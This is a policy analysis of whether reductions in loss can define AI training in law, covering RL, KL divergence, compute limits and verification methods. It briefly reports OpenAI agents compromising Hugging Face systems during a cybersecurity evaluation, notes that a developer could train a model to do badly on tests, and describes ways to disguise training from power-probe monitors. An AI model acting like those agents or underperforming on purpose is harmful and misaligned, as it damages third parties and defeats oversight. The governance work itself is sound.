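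| Model and problems | Success before RL | Success after RL | Loss before RL (nats per token) | Loss after RL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 11.0% | 38.6% | 2.57 | 3.55 |
| Qwen, MATH | 16.6% | 55.4% | 2.19 | 2.11 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 5.2% | 28.5% | 4.92 | 2.77 |
| Llama, MATH | 10.8% | 41.4% | 4.21 | 2.63 |

Success rose in all four cases, but the loss rose in one, barely changed in another and fell in two. The largest improvement, nearly 39 percentage points, came with a fall in loss of only 0.08 nats. A regulator could not have inferred the gain in ability from the change in loss, even though the loss was measured on the problems the models were learning to solve.

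Success and loss can rise together because lowering a correct answer's probability from 1 per cent towards zero barely changes the expected reward but can greatly increase the loss. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with a one-token answer, and gives every correct answer a probability of 0.1. Its success rate is 10 per cent and its loss is 2.30 nats. After RL, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on four questions and 0.0025 on the other six. Its success rate rises to about 40 per cent, but its loss also rises, to 3.60 nats, because of the low probabilities on those six questions.

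Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested a reward that avoids this problem: the log-probability of the correct answer after the model's own reasoning, which is the negative of the loss on that answer. With this reward, Qwen's loss on DeepScaleR fell to 0.59 nats. When always choosing the most probable token, the model solved 37.9 per cent of the problems, about the same as the 38.3 per cent solved by the model trained with the binary reward.

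If a law restricted training based on loss on correct answers, a developer could use the binary reward instead of the log-probability reward and get equally good results with a loss about 3 nats higher. Developers would still sometimes use the log-probability reward, because it is useful for tasks such as training on long proofs that no program can grade. But a limit that depends this heavily on an incidental choice of reward would not control ability.

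Some RL methods directly train models to predict ordinary text better. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) lets a model reason before predicting the next token of a document and rewards it if the prediction is right. In *RLP* (2025), the reward is the reduction in cross-entropy due to the model's reasoning. The paper reports that the trained model has lower loss than the base model on WikiText-103 and on a reasoning-focused dataset.

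A loss test could count these gains, but only if the examiner let the model reason before it predicted the reference text. The simplest protocol, which scores plain text directly, might miss them. Allowing reasoning at every token would require far more computation for each measurement, and the law would have to specify how much reasoning to allow.

### GPT-5 and the RL pauses of 2026

RL matters to a legal definition of training because it can replace much of pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it was better at many tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch attributes this to more post-training on a smaller model.

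Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch estimates that the new methods behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million. These are rough figures from limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

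A loss test would work badly for this change. With Chinchilla's scaling-law constants, cutting a model's pre-training compute to a tenth would raise its loss by 0.08 to 0.10 nats. If RL made up the difference in ability without lowering the loss, the examiner would still record a weaker model. A compute test would also work badly, because in Epoch's example the total cost of reaching the same performance falls from $202 million to $22 million.

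Epoch counts only the final training run. It thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5, because it estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. In September 2025, Epoch expected the reduction in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, which would soon make it a large share of the total.

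By 2026, OpenAI treated RL itself as potentially dangerous. In July, its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Separately, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened security and monitoring. It restarted its largest planned RL run only on 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

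OpenAI had already considered frontier RL runs among its highest-risk work because they can combine an advanced model with tools and network access. A law that counted only reductions in reference loss might not have covered the runs that OpenAI thought it had to stop. The risk also arises during the run, when a model can act on real systems. Measuring the loss of a finished checkpoint would be too late to prevent harm during the run, whatever reference data the examiner used.

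A process-based definition would cover the RL runs but not everything OpenAI paused. The Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation, which does not update the weights. OpenAI also temporarily stopped some use of its models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet. A government concerned about such incidents would need security rules for evaluations and internal use as well as a definition of training.

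### Loss on fixed correct solutions

One way to extend the loss test to RL is to use correct solutions as the reference data. The examiner would measure a model's loss on a fixed set of proofs, programs or worked answers, and count the reductions. Pre-training and RL would then both be measured in nats.

RL can raise a model's loss on reference data even as it improves the model's success rate, because most problems have many correct solutions and RL can make the model favour a few of them. Suppose two solutions to a problem are equally good. A model gives each a probability of 0.2 and solves the problem 40 per cent of the time. After RL, it gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.01, so its success rate is 91 per cent. If the reference data contains the second solution, the total loss on that solution rises from 1.6 to 4.6 nats.

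*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found this pattern in practice. It sampled solutions from a base model and measured their perplexity as RL changed the model. These solutions became less probable whether they were right or wrong. Several reference solutions for each problem would help, but nobody could list all the valid ways to write a long proof or program.

Measuring loss on only the final answer avoids differences in style, but Qwen's higher loss on DeepScaleR shows that this fails too. The result also depends on how many chains of reasoning the examiner samples. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 after one chain and 0.001 after another, the two losses average 3.51 nats. If the examiner instead averages the probabilities before taking the negative logarithm, the loss is 0.80 nats.

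The second calculation comes closer to the model's real chance of giving the answer. For the Qwen model after RL, Kwiatkowski and colleagues got a loss of 3.55 nats with one chain per problem but 2.38 with 32. A legal protocol would have to fix the number of chains, and any practical number would still overstate the loss on average.

### Score gains on fixed tasks

The examiner could instead give the model a fixed set of tasks with a trusted grader and measure the rise in its success rate. The examiner would control both the tasks and the grader, so a developer could not raise the score by switching to easier problems. This measure would work the same way for pre-training, fine-tuning and RL.

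Khatri and colleagues show that such scores can follow a predictable curve. In a study that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time, they held out 1,000 mathematics problems and tested their models on them every 100 training steps, with 16 answers to each problem. They fitted the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model successfully predicted the run's results up to 100,000 hours.

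This partly answers the timing objection to outcome tests, because a developer could forecast when a run would reach a legal limit. But the forecast requires early results from the same run, and it applies only to a fixed model, dataset and method. Khatri and colleagues found that different methods had different ceilings. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

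As with loss, adding up score gains would allow much more compute for the same legal increment near the top of the curve. Suppose a model's score starts at 0.25, with a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 4,000 hours and B = 1. Doubling the compute from 4,000 to 8,000 hours raises the score by 6 percentage points, while doubling it from 16,000 to 32,000 hours adds only about 3.

Gains on a fixed set of tasks may also not carry over to other tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, scores on the held-out problems kept rising after progress on other benchmarks had stalled. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a regulator would need a broader set of problems.

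Any fixed set eventually becomes too easy or leaks into the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A more capable successor could not improve on the perfect score. Because ExploitBench might have leaked, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

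The examiner would also have to specify how to choose each token of the model's answers. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues always chose the most probable token, the Qwen models trained with binary and log-probability rewards did equally well on DeepScaleR. When they sampled tokens at random, the binary-reward model solved 39 per cent of the problems and the log-probability model 26 per cent. An examiner could try several methods and record the best result, but this would increase the cost of testing, and a developer could still train a model to do badly on the test.

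Despite these weaknesses, score gains are closer than loss to what a regulator wants to know about RL. But using them would turn the law into a set of capability tests and give up the main advantage of loss, which is that an examiner can measure it without tasks, graders or sampled answers.

### Distance from the starting model

A third option is to measure how far RL moves a model from its starting point, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and trained models. This needs no grader, and it detects changes that don't affect reference loss.

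Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. In a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, the divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. In their language models, it explained 71 per cent. The relation was the same for RL and supervised fine-tuning, so an examiner could use one measure for both.

But a regulator wants to detect new abilities, and RL can add them with very little divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training on right-or-wrong rewards arrives at the successful model closest to the original. If the original model succeeds with probability p, the closest model that always succeeds is the one you would get by sampling from the original and discarding every wrong answer. Its divergence from the original, averaged over the new model's answers, is

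KL(new ‖ old) = ln(1/p)

Raising the success rate from 1 to 100 per cent therefore requires a divergence of only ln 100, or 4.6 nats per answer. For a 1,000-token answer, that is less than 0.005 nats per token.

A harmless change can produce a larger divergence. Suppose the original model begins one answer in a thousand with a greeting, and the developer trains it to do so every time. The divergence is at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A limit between 4.6 and 6.9 nats would therefore prohibit the model that had learned to greet users every time but permit the one that had learned to solve every problem.

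KL divergence, like Pacchiardi and colleagues' measure of changed behaviour, also counts changes that make a model worse. A rule based on it would restrict supervised fine-tuning more than RL, since supervised fine-tuning usually moves a model further for the same score on the new task. A regulator could use KL divergence to check whether a developer had changed a model since its last inspection, but a large divergence would be little help in judging whether the new model was more dangerous.

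The change in the weights is even less informative. In the experiment with digits and clothing, Shenfeld and colleagues tried three measures of weight change, which explained between 34 and 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The number of changed weights would also be an unreliable measure, because it depends on how the software stores numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. When Shenfeld and colleagues switched from bfloat16 to 32-bit numbers, the RL models performed identically, but their updates no longer left many weights unchanged.

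### Counting compute again

The last option is to count the compute used for RL, whatever happens to loss, reward or probabilities. MIRI's draft treaty already does this, since it treats RL as training and prohibits post-training above 10²³ FLOP. As the AlphaGo Zero example showed, the count has to include the computation that generates the answers.

R1-Zero would have been close to MIRI's limit. If an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, 100,000 chip-hours at full speed come to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40 per cent of that speed, the total is 1.4 × 10²³, which the treaty would prohibit. At 25 per cent, it is 0.9 × 10²³, which could be legal with approval. An inspector would therefore need good records of what the chips did, not just how many hours they ran.

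RL needs its own compute limit because it can have a large effect on a model's ability while using a small share of total training compute. Adding RL worth 3.75 per cent of pre-training compute barely changes the combined total, so a limit on that total would do little to restrict it. The RL limit would also need regular review if post-training compute kept growing as fast as Epoch described.

However, what RL achieves depends not only on compute but also on the method and the starting model. The change in numerical precision alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. A limit strict enough for the strongest starting models would therefore be stricter than necessary for weaker ones.

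A developer could also train one model with RL and then train a second on its outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from an RL-trained one and matched both its accuracy and its low level of forgetting. The second model's own training would involve no RL and might take little compute. Synthetic data creates the same gap, which Epoch AI also raises. To close it, a law would also have to count the compute that went into the training data, at least when the data came from a model above the limit.

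A drafter who still wanted a loss test could apply it to the whole model and add a separate FLOP limit for RL that includes the compute used to generate answers. The loss test would count efficiency gains in pre-training, and the FLOP limit would cover RL that leaves loss unchanged. Methods such as Reinforcement Pre-Training, which reward the model for predicting ordinary text, would fall under both. The developer would have to submit to loss measurements and keep full compute records, so the rule would lose much of the simplicity that made a single outcome test attractive.

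## Who can compute the loss, and what access it takes

Even if a law counted reinforcement learning by its compute, someone would still have to measure the loss for all other training. To measure the loss reduction from one update, an examiner needs the log-probability that the model assigns to every token of the reference text at the checkpoints before and after the update.

Both sides also have to know which checkpoints these were. The usual tool is a hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. A developer can therefore publish a checkpoint's hash during training without revealing the weights, and an examiner can later confirm that the file is the same. The hash does not show that the file came from the claimed training run or that the developer deploys that model.

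### The cost of a measurement

Scoring text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a reference text of 10 million tokens, one check costs

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Eight H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would finish one check in about ten minutes. Ten thousand checks would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Storing the checkpoints is also manageable. If all the model's parameters are active and each takes two bytes, 10,000 copies fill 2 petabytes.

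A careless protocol could make the checks take far more compute, though. If the examiner gives every token exactly 2,000 tokens of context and recalculates from scratch each time, the compute needed rises about 2,000-fold, and 10,000 checks take four times as much compute as the training run. If the examiner instead moves a 2,000-token window forward 1,000 tokens at a time and scores only the new tokens, each token has between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens of context, and the checks take only twice the basic amount of compute.

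### Five ways to get the reading

Access to the model is a much bigger problem than computing power. The examiner could get the figure in five ways:

| Route | What it reveals | What the parties have to trust | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the loss | Only the figure | The developer | Usable now |
| The examiner queries an interface | The text to the developer, log-probabilities to the examiner | The developer's server | Simple to build, but uncommon for leading closed models |
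| The examiner holds the weights | The whole model | The examiner's honesty and security | Usable now |
| Both sides use a sealed machine | Only the figure | The chip, its maker and the agreed program | Early, and probably not secure against every state |
| The developer supplies a cryptographic proof | The figure, and usually the text to the developer | The mathematics and the proof software | Research stage for large models |

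A developer may also present a model that performs below its ability, and none of these routes prevents that by itself.

### Reports and spot checks

Self-reporting is the easiest method to introduce. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on the company's own measurements, and rules in the EU, the US and China also require some self-reporting, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The board's independent scientists do not consider self-reporting a substitute for outside checks.

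An examiner could make false reporting riskier by checking a random sample of the reported losses. The developer would first publish the hash and loss of every checkpoint, and the examiner would then choose which ones to measure again. If 100 of 10,000 figures were false, re-measuring 200 would have about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one.

Random checks work less well if the law counts the reduction to the lowest loss, because the developer then needs to falsify only one figure. Re-measuring 200 randomly chosen checkpoints would catch it only 2 per cent of the time. The examiner should therefore measure every checkpoint that the developer deploys or trains further, and check the rest at random.

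Employees are another safeguard, because the engineers who run a large training job watch its loss closely and would notice a false report. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, both of which have strong precedents, to be effective for many kinds of claim.

### Which commercial interfaces still score supplied text

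Some interfaces that let customers send text to a model on the developer's computers made it simple to measure loss. The customer sent a text, asked the software to repeat it with log-probabilities, and set the number of new tokens to zero. The post *Possible bug?* on OpenAI's developer forum shows this method with an older model, text-davinci-003. The user complained that repeated calls with the same four-word question gave different values.

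Small random differences would hardly affect the average loss on a long text. If each log-probability had an independent error of 0.05 nats, the average over 10 million tokens would be wrong by about 0.00002 nats. A systematic difference would matter more, for example if the developer's server ran a compressed copy of the model.

OpenAI has largely moved away from this kind of interface. Its *Create completion* page still documents the options to repeat a text and return log-probabilities, but names only three old models: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three, and a later version of its list of upcoming shutdowns omits them. When OpenAI first labelled the interface "legacy", it had no plans to release new public models through it.

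OpenAI's Chat Completions interface returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model writes, plus up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, according to *Using logprobs* (2023). An examiner could send part of a passage and check whether its next token was among those five. This would take a separate request for each of the 10 million tokens, and it would give no value for any token outside the top five. Such a token has a probability of at most one sixth, so it adds at least about 1.8 nats to the total. The method would therefore miss many of the tokens that contribute most to the loss.

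Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format for its Claude models, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings among those its software ignores.

Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, still offers the older method. Its *Create Completion* has an option to repeat only the last part of a supplied text, which the company describes as useful for getting that part's log-probabilities. The example model is a version of Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot AI has published, so an examiner could download it and measure the loss without an interface.

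A law could require developers of closed models to give examiners a private interface, and the software would be easy to write. But the developer would see the reference text the first time it was used, so the text would no longer be secret after that. The examiner would also have to trust that the server had run the declared checkpoint and returned its real output.

### Giving the examiner the weights

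An examiner who has the weights can check their hash and measure the loss on any text without relying on the developer's server, but can also copy the model. For a domestic regulator, the main concern is probably theft, since its offices would become a target for anyone who wanted the weights. Under a treaty, handing a frontier model to a rival state might create the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

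On-site measurement is a compromise that needs no new technology. Inspectors would bring the reference text to the developer's premises, run the calculation on a machine with no outside connection, and leave with only the result. Each side would want to examine the machine first, and the developer might insist on destroying the machine's storage afterwards. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready yet.

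Self-reporting, fines and on-site measurement might be enough for a domestic law. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work points out that some of the methods would be excessive within one country, because companies are generally less willing than states to break the rules.

### Measuring on a sealed machine

A sealed machine uses confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that protects data even from the person operating the computer. The developer and the examiner first agree on a program that calculates the loss. The developer encrypts the weights and the examiner encrypts the reference text, so that only the protected part of the machine can read them. The chip then uses a secret key to sign a statement identifying the program it is running. The program checks the weights against the published hash, adds up the log-probabilities and releases only the total.

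Loss suits this arrangement better than most capability tests. The program that computes it is short enough for both sides to review, and it needs no grader. MIRI warns that secure hardware would not make up for weak capability tests, because evaluators still cannot keep up with the models. The method for calculating loss is well established, although it is still unclear how loss relates to danger.

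An examiner who can choose the text could learn secrets from even a single loss value. For example, they could submit one confidential document and infer from a very low loss that the developer had trained on it. The parties would have to agree on the length and source of each text, and on the number of loss measurements.

The hardware is the weak point, because a government that extracted a chip's secret key could sign a false statement about the program and its result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board does not expect confidential computing to withstand every state. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of sealed evaluation soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced government. MIRI repeated that warning in 2026.

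States could instead build and guard a facility together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme that combines special verification hardware inside ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that all parties have checked. It concludes that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that opinions on verification hardware range from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

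Those estimates cover much more than measuring loss. Once a developer has handed over a checkpoint, measuring its loss takes only a few chips, so two states could probably agree on one guarded machine long before they could monitor every data centre.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, then computes the loss on the agreed text and produces a proof that the computation used those weights and gave that result. The examiner can check the proof without seeing the weights. In the simplest version, the developer has to know the reference text to compute the loss.

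Researchers have produced such proofs for smaller language models, but creating one takes far more computation than the calculation it certifies. If it took 10,000 times as much, proving one check of the model with 100 billion active parameters would take 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Shortening the text from 10 million tokens to 100,000 would reduce the compute needed for the proof to about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It would also make the sampling error ten times as large, at roughly 0.009 nats, although using the same text before and after an update would cancel much of that error.

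Proof software also usually works with whole numbers, so the developer would have to round the model's calculations. The certified loss could then differ slightly from the model's loss in normal use, and the law would have to allow for the difference.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and its powers would already support several of these routes. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when those documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other suitable technical means, including source code.

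A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to ask for an interface that scores supplied text, even if the provider does not offer one to customers. Article 92 does not mention weights, so a provider might dispute a demand to hand them over.

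These powers would not be enough to run a loss test. They exist to enforce the Act's current duties, none of which depends on a fall in loss. The Commission must give reasons and set a deadline for each request, which suits occasional investigations better than regular measurements during a training run. A cumulative test also needs earlier checkpoints, and the Act does not require providers to keep all of them. A legislature that wanted such a test would have to require providers to save checkpoints, publish their hashes and provide access at set intervals.

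### What inspectors can learn from the chips

Inspectors without any access to a model can still learn something about training from the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open-weight models, or did one of 25 other tasks. A classifier used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

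The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the step that changes the weights. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip draws less power for a moment. The chip's own sensors also report power use, but the operator controls the software that reads them and could forge or replay the figures. An inspector's probe avoids this problem, but it requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

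Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways to disguise training as inference. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the disguises. The other disguise hid small updates among ordinary inference, and the classifier caught 48 to 88 per cent of that training. An additional rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The results are promising, but they come from one chip and models with at most 21 billion parameters.

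A probe can therefore detect whether weights are changing, which is central to a process-based definition, but it cannot measure the loss. When a developer trains the same model on two different texts, the chip performs nearly the same operations on the same number of weights, so the power readings would look much alike whether the loss fell by 0.1 nats or not at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise notes that power meters cannot reveal the content of a computation.

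Inspectors can combine such observations with records of what each chip did. In the approach Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre logs its work and inspectors repeat part of it on a computer that both sides trust. Repeating the steps between two checkpoints could also help show that both came from the declared run, which a hash alone cannot do. The data centre must then show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a prohibited run.

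Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips and its records account for 99 per cent of their time over 30 days. That leaves 72,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough for about 10²³ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. That is the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty, so the inspectors would need better records.

The remaining hours limit how much hidden computation could have taken place, but they can't be used to calculate an equivalent limit on the fall in loss, which would also depend on the starting model, the data and the method.

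Inspectors could also restrict how the chips communicate. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow connections to the outside. The slow connections would carry enough text to answer users but not the much larger data flow needed to train a model efficiently across many groups. This could prevent a large training run without anyone measuring its loss.

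### Why a loss test depends on declared runs

An examiner can measure the loss only of a model that the developer has declared or that somebody has found. If a developer declares one training run and carries out another in secret, a sealed machine could measure the declared model's loss with perfect accuracy, and the examiner would still learn nothing about the secret model. The same problem arises if a developer copies a declared checkpoint to another data centre and continues training it there.

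A loss-based law would therefore have to require developers to declare training before it starts. This requirement could cover any run whose forecast loss was below a limit, and an honest developer could often make that forecast. But inspectors looking for undeclared runs would have no model to measure and no forecast to check. They would have to look for chips, electricity use or unexplained computing time, so in practice the law would also need a rule based on compute.

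Compute is easier to find than data or algorithms because large-scale training needs a lot of physical equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check for this notification before providing large amounts of compute. At first, the system would cover only large training runs.

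Developers could try to avoid such checks by renting computers in another country or splitting a run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips at each site, install cameras and check that no chips had left. Even fairly small sites might need monitoring, because 5,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft, in about six days.

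Inspectors who track chips would probably not notice a small fine-tuning run that one H100 could finish in just over an hour. A loss test would not detect it either if the developer kept the model private.

Loss becomes more useful once an undeclared model's weights are public, because an examiner can download them and measure the loss within minutes, without the developer's help. The examiner may never learn how much compute went into the model, since its performance allows only a rough estimate and the records may be missing or false. By then, other people can download the weights too, so the measurement could support a penalty but could not undo the release.
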